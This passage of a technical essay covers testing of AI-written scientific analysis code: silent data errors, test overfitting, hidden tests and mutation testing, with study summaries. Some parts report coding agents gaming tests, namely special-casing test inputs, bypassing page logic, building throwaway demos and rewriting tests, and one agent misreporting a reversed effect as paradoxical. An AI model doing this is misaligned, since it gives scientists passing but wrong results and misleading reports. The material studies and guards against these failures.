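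Now suppose that the −9s are handled correctly, but somebody combines two exports of the score table without noticing that they contain the same rows:

```python
scores = pd.concat([first_export, second_export])   # every score twice
data = people.merge(scores, on="id", how="inner")   # 400 rows, no warning
```

Duplicating every score leaves both means unchanged, so the difference is still 2.0. But the program now counts 194 treated scores and 198 control scores as if each came from a different person. With twice as many scores and nearly the same variances, the standard error shrinks by a factor of about √2, from 0.43 to 0.30, which makes the result look more precise than the data justify. If the treatment had no effect, a test meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of trials would do so in about 17%.

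The four-row test passes in both cases because its table contains no −9 and no repeated id. The test checks only the difference, so duplicating its rows would not expose the second fault. To catch that fault, the test would also have to check the standard error, which would fall from 1.41 to 0.82.

### Why test data are too clean

Invented test tables are usually cleaner than real data, because the people who write them keep them simple and leave out problems they don't know about. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much results on clean data can overstate a model's ability. Experts wrote 53 questions about real tables, such as one asking for the average taxi fare per mile, and cleaned the tables by hand. They then introduced one kind of problem at a time, in at most 10% of the rows. All the models were told to watch for these kinds of problem.

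With Python available, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables. It got 54.7% right when some values were placeholders such as −1 or 9999, 50.9% when some cells were empty, and 41.1% when columns contradicted each other, such as a ride that ended before it began. The perfect score on clean tables did not reveal these weaknesses. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

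### A clinical analysis repeated 27 times

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent working on real medical data. The data came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and covered 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, with 118,255 clinic visits over about 12 years. A published study of the same data, with public R code, provided a reference analysis.

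The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used in three modes: a chat window, a coding tool and a more autonomous mode called Cowork. They gave it three tasks and ran each one three times in each mode, for 27 runs. In the first task, the agent only proposed research questions. In the second, it received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the third, it received a detailed plan based on the published methods.

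One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference of 184 to a strict inequality. The program used "less than" or "greater than" where it should also have accepted equal values.

The results gave little sign of this error. The estimated median time was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whether or not the run left out those eyes. In most of the affected runs, the estimated influence of initial eyesight, converted to the same units, was also almost identical to the published estimate. The error did little damage here, but a similar boundary error could matter more if the excluded patients had unusual outcomes.

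Repeating the analysis would not have helped either. All six runs in the chat and coding modes lost the same 184 eyes, and a majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong group. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that a model's wrong solutions to the same software repair task were also nearly identical from run to run.

The detailed plan mostly fixed the boundary. One of the nine runs using it failed completely. Wu and colleagues write that the other eight all had the right number of eyes, but their table lists 5,809 for one of them.

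However, another error became common. The agent included the number of injections in the regression formula, even though it had been told in the plan to leave it out and given the reason. In four of the eight runs, this or another fault substantially changed the estimated effect of initial eyesight. The published hazard ratio was 1.434, meaning that eyes that could read five more letters at the start reached the target at about a 43% higher rate. Those four runs gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, while the other four gave about 1.43.

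One of the four had another serious fault. The analysis divides each eye's follow-up into periods, with one row per period, but the agent's Python code divided it too finely and produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients by outcome, rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one. For another outcome, the same run got the direction of an effect backwards. In its summary, the agent called the finding paradoxical rather than a possible mistake.

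A detailed plan did not guarantee correct code. The agent's most detailed plan said to exclude the number of injections, but the code included that variable. The least detailed plan led to code that selected the correct group of eyes. The agent was much better at copying its results into text, which it did accurately in nearly every run. Of the 17 written summaries, the reviewer rated eight satisfactory on every criterion, found minor issues in seven and serious problems in two.

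A researcher with six years of experience in clinical data analysis found the coding errors, and the person who did the original analysis confirmed them. The researcher compared each run's numbers with the published ones and read the code wherever they differed. This method can miss mistakes that don't change the results, and a scientist with a new dataset has no published numbers to compare with. The original analysis wrongly treated two eyes from the same patient as unrelated, and the agent reproduced this flaw.

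The study covers one model and one dataset, so its rates may not apply elsewhere. The dataset had also been cleaned by hand before publication, which removed many opportunities for errors in reading and cleaning the data.

### How often agents make silent data errors

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. She named the right dataset in each question, but the program still had to choose the right rows and units. She ran each question three times under four conditions. In some conditions, the model also received a card that explained the dataset's codes.

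| Help given to the model | Programs that ran, out of 90 | Silent errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, one attempt | 71 | 46 (65%) |
| With the card, one attempt | 69 | 23 (33%) |
| With the card, up to three attempts with error messages | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| With the card, up to three attempts without error messages | 87 | 18 (21%) |

With the card, 4 runs selected the wrong data, down from 39, so most of these errors came from missing information about the codes. Extra attempts helped mainly by replacing programs that failed to run or returned output in the wrong format. Error messages did not change the number of correct answers, because a program that selects the wrong country or year usually produces no error message.

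These rates depend partly on the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it had the right number but the wrong unit or format. In an earlier run of the experiment, Necula gave incomplete instructions about the output format, and the score in the third condition was 23.4 percentage points lower. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) found similar problems in another data benchmark, where unclear tasks and wrong reference answers made some correct programs look faulty.

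Yan and colleagues counted silent errors on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. An existing agent, DS-STAR, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those 580, or 38% of all tasks, it returned a wrong result that looked normal.

Yan and colleagues then tested their own system, which checks certain operations while the analysis runs. For example, it rejects a join that doesn't say how rows should match. Silent errors fell from 405 to 289, although the new system also gave its agent more information about the files. Among the results delivered, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Other groups should check the size of the improvement, since Yan and colleagues designed the system. Still, it is plausible that transformation errors would fall more, because a program can detect a missing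 join condition without knowing the research question, while choosing the right patients or years usually depends on that question.

A data error can even improve the score on the final task. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave coding agents the data, code and text of eight neuroscience papers and asked them to convert the data into a common format. A supplied program then used the converted data to predict an animal's behaviour or the experimental conditions from the animal's brain activity. All 48 runs of Claude Code and Codex finished, but only 11 matched a human-made reference on every measure, though some of the others may have been valid alternatives. In one run, the agent averaged the brain activity over periods that were too long. This removed much of the detail the data were meant to capture, yet the predictions were more accurate than those from the reference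 data.

Unlike in the Moorfields study, the agents often made different mistakes when they repeated a task. Comparing several runs can therefore reveal some errors, but not those that an agent makes every time.

Zhang and Branson also asked AI agents to review the conversions. One human evaluator had marked 159 of 1,236 decisions as wrong or concerning. Without the reference solutions, Claude flagged 45 of these and Codex 89. With the reference solutions, Claude flagged 114 and Codex 137, but both also flagged hundreds of decisions that the evaluator had accepted. A second human evaluator flagged only 95 of the 159, so some of the decisions were debatable. Newer models and better instructions improved the conversions, but even the best combination, Claude Opus 5 with a revised prompt, still made errors.

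## Test overfitting

Test overfitting happens when code fits the particular tests used to judge it, so it passes them but fails on other valid inputs. Statistical models overfit in the same way when they match their training data closely but predict new data badly. Most of the errors described so far would exist even if no one tested the code, but when people or agents use test results to decide which code to keep, the tests also affect which errors remain.

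### Revision, selection and special-casing

An agent can overfit by revising its code until it passes the visible tests, which are the tests it can see or run while it works. Suppose the trial program lacks its recoding line, and a visible test uses scores of 12, 14 and −9 for the treated arm and 10 and 12 for the control arm. The program returns −5.33 instead of 2.0. The agent sees that the treated mean is wrong and adds a line that removes −9 from the treated scores, and the test passes. The real data also have a −9 in the control arm, which the new line doesn't remove, so the program reports an incorrect difference of 2.20.

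Selection can have the same effect without changing any program. If a scientist asks for 50 programs and keeps the first one that passes this test, the test rejects only programs with faults it can detect. A program that ignores −9 in the control arm is as likely to pass as a correct one.

Code can also check for the test inputs and handle them differently from other data. For example, a program might return 2.0 whenever the table has five rows and run a faulty calculation otherwise.

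Revision and selection can happen without any intent to deceive. The agent in the example repaired the only fault it could see, and the scientist who keeps the first passing program isn't hiding anything. Special-casing is sometimes deliberate, but an agent that does it may just be following an instruction to make the tests pass. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a test that typed text into a web page faster than any real user would, before the page had finished loading, so the text disappeared. The agent bypassed the page's normal event handling to pass the test.

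Code that wasn't overfitted to the tests can also fail on a case that nobody specified. Suppose one clinic recorded refusals as −8 and never told the statistician. A program that recodes only −9 will give a wrong answer, but it would have done so even if its author had never seen a test. A better specification would fix this. It is often hard to tell from the finished code whether a failure came from overfitting or from an incomplete specification, so a record of the agent's earlier versions and test runs is useful.

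### Hard tasks and repeated attempts

Suppose a test suite has a miss rate of 0.05, meaning that 5% of wrong programs pass it. If 600 of 1,000 candidate programs for an easy task were correct, 20 of the 400 wrong ones would pass, making up 3% of the 620 passes. If only 100 of 1,000 candidates for a hard task were correct, 45 of the 900 wrong ones would pass, making up 31% of the 145 passes, although the suite rejects the same share of wrong programs in both cases. If only 1% of candidates were correct, 83% of the programs that passed would be wrong.

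More attempts do not lower the share of accepted programs that are wrong. With one attempt at the hard task, the scientist gets a correct program 10% of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests 4.5% of the time, and no passing program the rest of the time. With up to 20 attempts, stopping at the first pass, the first two figures rise to 66% and 30%. The scientist almost always gets a passing program, but 31% of accepted programs are still wrong.

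Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern with older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model wrote many solutions to short programming exercises. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the solutions that passed the original tests. Among these solutions, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, mostly on exercises with poor original tests. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

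The number of failed attempts before a pass is also informative, because hard tasks usually take more attempts. If half of a scientist's tasks are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one, about 8% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 27% of those that pass on the fifth. A scientist who receives a passing program therefore has reason to ask how many others failed first.

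The hard task produces 45 wrong passes for every 100 correct ones, so accepting a pass does more harm than good if the harm from a wrong program is more than about 2.2 times the benefit of a correct one. When Stroebl and colleagues accounted for this harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free, and for some weak models it was zero.

### How feedback raises the miss rate

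In these calculations the miss rate stayed at 0.05 because no attempt depended on earlier test results. Revisions do depend on them, so the miss rate can change. Suppose an agent revises the 380 programs that failed on the easy task. Half become correct, a quarter become wrong programs that pass, and a quarter still fail.

| | Correct | Wrong but passing | Wrong and failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 600 | 20 | 380 |
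| After revision | 790 | 115 | 95 |

The miss rate rises from 20 in 400 (5%) to 115 in 210 (55%). More programs are correct than before, but the share of passing programs that are wrong also rises, from 3% to 13%.

I've invented these proportions, but the miss rate rises for a general reason. An agent changes its code when a test fails, but nothing prompts it to fix a fault that no test detects. If it submits only after every visible test passes, those tests have missed every wrong program it submits. The miss rate among its submissions is therefore 100%, and passing those tests gives no further evidence that a submission is correct.

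### Overfitting in program repair

Researchers measured overfitting before language models wrote much code. Early repair tools searched for small edits that made a program pass its tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) examined two of these tools. GenProg combines and mutates edits over many rounds, while TrpAutoRepair tries single edits at random. Both overfitted, even though neither had any intentions.

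The faulty programs were students' attempts at six short homework exercises in C. Each exercise had two independent test suites, so the researchers could use one to guide the repairs and hold back the other. With both tools, the median repair passed every test in the first suite but only 75% of those in the second. Weaker suites led to more overfitting. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to improve the program. The students overfitted too, even though they saw only how many tests they had passed, not the tests themselves.

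Some early rates were much higher. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study in which 92–98% of the passing repairs from three tools were wrong, and a 2018 study that put the rate at 73–81%.

Language models write better repairs, but these can still overfit to the tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied 449 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, one system wrote a repair, and another used the same model to write a test from the issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the generated test immediately, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests that decided whether the issue was resolved. The study counts all 50 as overfitting, but some may have been incomplete instead, since the model had not used the generated test to write them.

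The researchers then let the model revise the remaining code and tests for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 repairs passed, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate among passing repairs to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. The rate may be higher among revised repairs because of the feedback or because the remaining issues were harder, and the study does not separate the two. When the researchers told Claude only whether the test passed, it produced 14 new passing repairs, but 8 of them still failed the hidden tests.

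These samples are small and the models are now old, but *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), which includes GPT-5, also reports that overfitted repairs are frequent and can pass developers' tests. *SpecBench* (2026) used larger projects, with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them, for example in a database query that selects, joins and groups data. Every model could pass essentially all the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden results grew as the tasks became more complex. *SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking, but a program whose features work separately and fail together could also be an honest, unfinished attempt.

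*Building to the Test* (2026) has clearer evidence that tests can divert an agent from its task. Agents that could see the tests for a software library passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library itself was missing or unused. Without the tests, though, the agents built less of the library than requested, so removing every visible test is not a good solution. Agents can also exploit tests by rewriting them, as they did in 12% of the wrong submissions that Hamdi and colleagues studied.

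### Public and private tests of scientific code

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between visible and hidden tests on research code. Its 119 tasks come from 98 GitHub repositories in 20 fields, most often chemistry, materials science and biology. The agent has to repair a known fault in 52 tasks, find the cause of a scientific discrepancy in 49, and make several parts of a program work together in 18. The code for a task averages about 80,600 lines.

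The agent receives the code, a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs and public tests for debugging. After it submits a repair, the researchers run private tests in a separate environment. These tests change the scale of the data, the boundary conditions or the order of the inputs, and some check for hard-coded answers.

In one task, a program reassembles molecules split across the edge of a simulated box, and the order in which the bonds are listed must not affect the result. In another, a program maps numbered brain regions onto a surface. The numbers are only labels, so averaging regions 2 and 4 to get region 3 would be wrong. Missing samples must also stay missing.

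The public and private scores below are the average shares of tests passed. The last column is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every private test.

| Model | Public score | Private score | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.1% | 63.6% | 31.9% |
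| Nex N2 | 93.3% | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.3% | 61.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

The gap between the public and private scores ranges from 22 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 to 45 for Qwen3.5. These two models have the same public score, but Opus 5 solved 57 tasks and Qwen3.5 only 17. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every public test on every task, but 69 of its 119 submissions failed at least one private test, so the public tests missed all 69 failures, a miss rate of 100%.

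Overfitting does not explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the public materials from revealing the location of the fault or the private checks. They also didn't run the agents without public tests, so the study cannot show how many failures came from fitting code to those tests. Their manual review of the failed attempts gives some indication. Added up over the eight agents, the failures fall into four groups:

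| Why the repair failed | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the science or lacked the necessary knowledge | 177 (28%) |
| It fixed the visible symptom without tracing the cause | 98 (15%) |
| It fixed one part of the program but left related parts wrong or incompatible | 211 (33%) |
| It handled the observed case but did not apply the same scientific principle to others | 153 (24%) |

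The failures most like test overfitting are fixing only the symptom and handling only the observed case. Together they make up 39% of all failures. For Claude Opus 5, they make up 13 of 58 failures, excluding four attempts that failed for technical reasons.

Giving agents more scientific background did not reliably improve their results. On 91 tasks, Xu and colleagues compared results with and without additional material such as explanations, excerpts from papers and expert guidance. The material raised exact success from 16.5% to 23.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lowered it from 36.3% to 31.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers do not claim that either change is statistically significant.

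### Hidden tests and their limits

Hidden tests, which run only after the agent submits its code, are the usual remedy for overfitting. In the revision example, 115 of the 905 passing programs were wrong, and a hidden suite that missed 5% of those would leave about six. But the hidden suite has to detect faults that the visible tests miss. If neither suite includes a −9 in the control arm, hiding one of them won't help with that fault.

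In the trial, the scientist could hide the seven-participant test, which has a −9 in each arm, from the agent and run it once at the end. The program that removes −9 only from the treated scores would return 7.0 instead of 2.0. If the scientist then tells the agent what went wrong and the agent revises its code, the test is no longer hidden, and a later pass is weaker evidence.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for holdout sets, the data that analysts keep back to check a statistical model. Suppose any analysis chosen in advance has a probability of at most β of giving a misleading result on the holdout set. An analyst who gets k yes-or-no answers from that set could see any of 2ᵏ sequences of answers and choose a different analysis for each, so the probability that the final analysis is misleading is at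 most 2ᵏβ. With β = 0.001, five answers raise this limit from 0.1% to 3.2%. After ten, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be much smaller than this worst-case limit.

They also simulated the problem. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records, and every record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a model. The model appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout set.

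One way to reduce overfitting is to release less information about the holdout results. When the training and holdout results roughly agree, a method called Thresholdout only confirms the agreement. When they don't, it returns an answer with random noise added, and after a fixed number of disagreements it stops returning results. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in a simulation, but its mathematical guarantee requires hundreds of thousands of holdout records even to keep errors within ten percentage points. Research programs have far fewer independent hidden tests than that.

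A simpler precaution is to run a hidden test suite on successive versions of a program and retire the suite after the first failure. Ten runs can then produce only 11 sequences of results (all passes, or a first failure on any of the ten runs) instead of 1,024. The suite should also report as little as possible. In *Rebuild Dossier*, failure messages from the hidden tests could reveal the exact text required to pass, so an agent could learn the answers by running the tests again.

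Hidden tests can also reject valid solutions. A hidden test for the trial might require the program to return the difference and standard error in that order, while a correct program returns a labelled table. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows that such conventions can affect results. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4–5 percentage points higher when they could see the tests from earlier requests. These tests helped the models avoid breaking existing features, but they also revealed names and conventions that later hidden tests relied on.

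Having an agent write the hidden tests does not avoid this. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write checks from written specifications, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) evaluates tests by counting both the wrong repairs they accept and the correct ones they block. When a program fails a hidden test, someone should first check whether the specification requires the tested behavior, without showing the agent the test.

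## Mutation testing: how it measures a test suite

A hidden test suite protects against overfitting only if it detects faults that the visible tests miss, and neither the number of tests nor their coverage shows whether it does. Mutation testing measures this more directly by running the suite on mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain one small deliberate change. The share of mutants that pass is an estimate of the miss rate m, provided the changes resemble real mistakes.

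### The procedure

1. Run the suite on the original program. Every test should pass, because a test that already fails gives no information about the mutants. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, ignore such tests when they count kills.
2. Make the mutants and discard any that cannot run.
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives.
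4. Count the killed mutants and calculate the mutation score.
5. Read the survivors. Some may be equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. The rest show that an input or an assertion is missing.
6. Write tests that pass on the original and fail on those survivors, then run the suite again.

The simple mutation score divides the kills by the number of mutants. The more accurate version leaves out the equivalent ones:

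mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The mutation score measures only how well the tests distinguish the program from its mutants. If the expected answers in step 6 are copied from the program's own output, the score therefore rises even when the program is wrong.

### Five mutants of the trial program

The trial's four-row test gives 100% code coverage. These are its results on five mutants:

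| Change to the program | Difference returned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the treated mean from the control mean | −2.0 | Killed |
| Use medians instead of means | 2.0 | Survives |
| Divide by n instead of n − 1 when computing each variance | 2.0 | Survives |
| Delete the line that recodes −9 | 2.0 | Survives |
| Replace the inner join with a left join from the participant table | 2.0 | Survives, equivalent |

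The mutants that use the median survive because the median of two numbers is also their mean. The third mutant returns a standard error of 1.0 instead of 1.41, but no assertion checks it. The fourth behaves differently only if the data contain a −9.

The left join keeps participants who have no row in the score table and gives them a missing score. The program neither averages nor counts missing scores, so both versions return the same two numbers for any pair of tables. If the program also reported how many participants it had analysed, the two joins could give different counts and the mutant would no longer be equivalent.

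The suite therefore kills one of the four non-equivalent mutants, so its score is 25%, or 20% if the equivalent mutant is counted. If these four were typical of real mistakes, m would be 0.75, and a pass would raise the chance that the program is correct from 60% to only 67%.

### A test for the survivors

The survivors show what the next test needs: scores whose mean and median differ, a −9, and a check of the standard error.

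```python
def test_uneven_scores():
    people = pd.DataFrame({"id": range(1, 8),
                           "arm": ["treated"] * 4 + ["control"] * 3})
    scores = pd.DataFrame({"id": range(1, 8),
                           "score": [11, 12, 16, -9, 8, 12, 13]})
    diff, se = analyse(people, scores)
    assert diff == 2.0
    assert abs(se - np.sqrt(14 / 3)) < 1e-9
```

The three valid treated scores average 13 and the control scores average 11. Both arms have a variance of 7, so the standard error is √(7/3 + 7/3), or about 2.16.

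| Program | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.16 |
| Medians | 0.0 | 2.16 |
| Variances divided by n | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| No recoding of −9 | −3.5 | 5.81 |
| Left join | 2.0 | 2.16 |

The new test kills all three survivors, which brings the score to four out of four, but m isn't necessarily zero. The test was written to kill these particular mutants, so only new mutants can give a fair estimate of m. For example, the program that recodes −9 only in the treated arm passes both tests and still reports 2.20 on the real data. The earlier test with a −9 in each arm would catch that program, but it would miss the one that uses medians because its scores are evenly spaced, so the suite needs both that test and the new one.

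Some survivors can be killed without new data. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) looked in several Java projects for survivors that had already produced a wrong value inside the program during an existing test. It found that adding assertions to existing tests could kill between 19% and 84% of the survivors, depending on the project. In the trial, an assertion on the standard error in the four-row test would kill one of the three survivors.

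### Two assumptions about mistakes

Each mutant contains one small change, but real mistakes can be much larger. The competent programmer hypothesis, one of two assumptions from the 1970s that connect mutants to real mistakes, holds that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. If a program passes its tests and all its close alternatives fail, Budd and colleagues therefore conclude only that the program is either correct or "pathological", meaning that its author was not a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task.

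The other assumption is the coupling effect. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

The first assumption fits only some model-written code well. In the Moorfields study, the agent left out 184 eyes apparently because of a strict inequality, which is a one-character mistake and a standard mutation. But Xu and colleagues attributed 28% of failed repairs to misunderstood or missing scientific knowledge. An agent with that problem can write clean, consistent code for the wrong calculation, and no small change would correct it.

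Coupling depends more on the kind of fault than on who wrote the program. Budd and colleagues proved a version of it for decision tables, which specify an action for each combination of yes-or-no conditions. Their proof requires every rule to have a different set of actions. When they dropped that requirement, they found two tables that agree on a set of inputs that kills every mutant of the first table but differ on another input. In the trial, the recoding of −9 in only one arm is a similar exception.

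If an agent has revised a program until the visible tests pass, mutants of the final version still show where those tests are weak. But the mutants cannot be used to estimate the chance that the tests would catch a mistake the agent left in the program, because the tests have already missed any such mistake.

### Mutations for analysis code

General mutation tools mostly change arithmetic signs, comparisons and constants. Analysis code also needs changes that imitate mistakes in handling data:

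| What to change | Example | What a test needs to kill the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Join type | Inner to left, in a program that counts participants | A participant with no row in the score table |
| Filter boundary | `<=` to `<` | A row exactly on the boundary |
| Axis | Column means to row means | A table in which the two differ |
| Missing-value rule | Skip missing scores to count them as 0 | A missing score |
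| Unit constant | 365.25 days in a year to 365 | A tolerance smaller than the 0.07% difference |
| Random seed | 42 to 43 | A comparison with the exact output for seed 42 |

In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) applied four changes of this kind to published research code. The changes were adding 1 to a random seed, adding 1 to the number of cross-validation folds, allowing newer versions of a software library, and stopping a program from keeping each group's proportion the same when it split the data. He then ran an existing check from each project, such as its test suite or a documented example.

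He chose 39 cases before running anything, but only 24 of the original programs ran, even after he restored their software environments. In one of these, the change had no effect because the computer installed the same library version as before. The existing checks detected 2 of the other 23 mutants, both of them changes in library versions. None of the six test suites in this group detected its mutant. In the main batch of 29 cases, 22 of the checks required only that the program finish without an error.

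The sample is small, and the right result for a seed mutant depends on the purpose of the test. A test meant to reproduce a published number exactly should detect a new seed. A test meant to check a scientific conclusion is too strict if it fails on a new seed, because the conclusion should hold for other seeds too. All five seed mutants in the main batch survived, but this doesn't show that the results depended on the seed, and Shulepov distinguishes a surviving mutant from an irreproducible project.

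A more revealing mutation would give every process of a parallel simulation the same seed, which a good test should always detect.

### Tolerances and random output

A test's tolerance can determine whether a mutant survives. In the new trial test, dividing the variances by n makes the standard error 18% too small, so the test kills this mutant with a 5% tolerance but not with a 20% tolerance. At 20%, adding more tests with three or more valid scores per arm wouldn't help, because the error shrinks as the number of scores grows.

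*Mutation Sensitivity Testing* (Hook and Kelly, 2009) found the same pattern in scientific code, where reducing the tolerance was often more effective than running additional tests. It also found that a few well-designed tests could detect many faults. The experiments used MATmute, which mutates programs written in MATLAB, a language for numerical computing. MATmute runs each mutant on the scientist's tests and measures how far its output moves from the original program's, so the scientist can see which mutants a given tolerance would miss.

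These relative errors also show which changes matter, whereas the mutation score counts each change as one mutant. On the real trial data, dividing by n would barely change the standard error, but deleting the recoding would cut the difference by almost a quarter.

A smaller tolerance can also reject more correct programs, as *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) describes. An oracle based on error bounds can improve on a single fixed tolerance. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested one on low-precision programs for graphics processors. On the same main inputs, the oracle killed 116 of 124 mutants, while the fixed tolerances killed between 59 and 83. One default tolerance killed 40 of 53 mutants in one library and none of 44 in another, so a tolerance that works for one program may be useless for another.

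Random output can also make a test fail on mutants that are no worse than the original program. If a simulation test fails on 5% of runs even when the program is correct, running it once on each of 100 equivalent mutants will appear to kill about five of them. A fixed seed makes the results repeatable, but a mutant that draws one extra random number changes all the draws that follow. A test that requires an exact match would then kill it even if its results were statistically just as good. Comparing averages over several seeds, with a tolerance based on how much the results vary between seeds, reduces both problems but takes more runs.

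### Computing time and equivalent mutants

If a suite takes 3 minutes, running it on 400 mutants takes 20 hours on one machine, or about an hour split across 20 machines. A random sample of 100 mutants would take five hours on one machine, and the standard error of the estimated score would be at most 5 percentage points. Stopping at the first failed test saves time on killed mutants, but the whole suite must run for each survivor. Using small test tables saves the most time. The two trial tests run so quickly that computing time hardly matters.

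Reading the surviving mutants can take longer than running the tests. If 100 of the 400 mutants survive and each takes five minutes to understand, reading them takes more than eight hours. No program can do all of this reading, because no general method can determine whether two programs are equivalent.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 5–20% for the share of mutants that are equivalent, while Chang and colleagues report 3.45% for mutants written by a language model. In the example with 300 kills out of 400, the simple score is 75%. The corrected score is 79% if 5% of the mutants are equivalent and 94% if 20% are. Someone who doesn't read the surviving mutants to see which are equivalent can't tell whether the suite is mediocre or very good.

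### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that resemble mistakes a person might make. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, search a collection of 130,000 real bugs for bugs in similar code and show them to the model as examples. In one case, the model changed a program so that it counted a dataset's columns instead of its rows. This is a plausible mistake in data analysis, and a rule that only swaps arithmetic signs and comparisons would never produce it.

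Chang and colleagues' method alternates between one agent that writes mutants and another that writes tests to kill them. In a trial on 50 real Java bugs, the resulting tests found 54%. Tests written against mutants from a rule-based tool found 46%, only four fewer bugs. When the testing agent received information about unexecuted code instead of surviving mutants, its tests found 34%. This suggests that surviving mutants are more useful feedback than coverage, although the sample is small. The agents also worked from the corrected version of each program, which a scientist with a new analysis doesn't have.

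Kiele and colleagues went further and showed the model the existing tests. They used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval (164 exercises) and MBPP (378). For each exercise, the model received the problem, a correct solution and a few basic tests, on average 7.7 for HumanEval and 3 for MBPP. It had to introduce a subtle fault so that the solution would still pass all those tests but fail on other valid inputs. It had one attempt and could not run any code.

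A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed the basic tests but failed at least one test in a much larger suite. The researchers compared this method with making the same request without the tests, and with mutmut, a tool that applies fixed rules. The language model figures are from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models they tried.

| Source of the mutants | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
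|---|---|---|
| Model shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The weakest model, GPT 4.1 Mini, also improved on HumanEval when it saw the tests, but only from 5.5% to 31.7%.

The percentages overstate the model's lead over mutmut because they are shares of the mutants each produced. The model wrote one mutant per exercise, while mutmut produced about 17 per exercise on HumanEval. In total, mutmut produced 126 verified faults there and the model produced 144. The model's main advantage is that it leaves a person far fewer useless mutants to sort through. Seeing the tests also helps the model much less when it gets feedback after failed attempts. With up to three attempts and feedback after each, Gemini reached 83.5% on HumanEval without seeing the tests at the start and 98.2% with them.

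Mutants from this method can't provide a mutation score, because the model designs them to survive. A low score would reflect the model's skill at evading tests, and the suite might still catch most ordinary mistakes. The method is useful for finding missing tests, but estimating m requires mutants chosen without looking at the suite.

Research code also has no larger suite to confirm that a surviving mutant is really faulty, so a person has to decide. In Kiele and colleagues' study, 65 of Gemini's mutants passed even the larger suites, and one of the researchers judged 49 to be real faults and 9 to be equivalent. The other 7 depended on something the exercise left unclear, such as which value to keep when merged dictionaries contain the same key. The trial similarly leaves unclear what a repeated id means. A mutant that keeps only the first score for a repeated id would pass both tests,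 and nobody could call it right or wrong until the statistician decided.

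## How well coverage and mutation scores predict the detection of real errors

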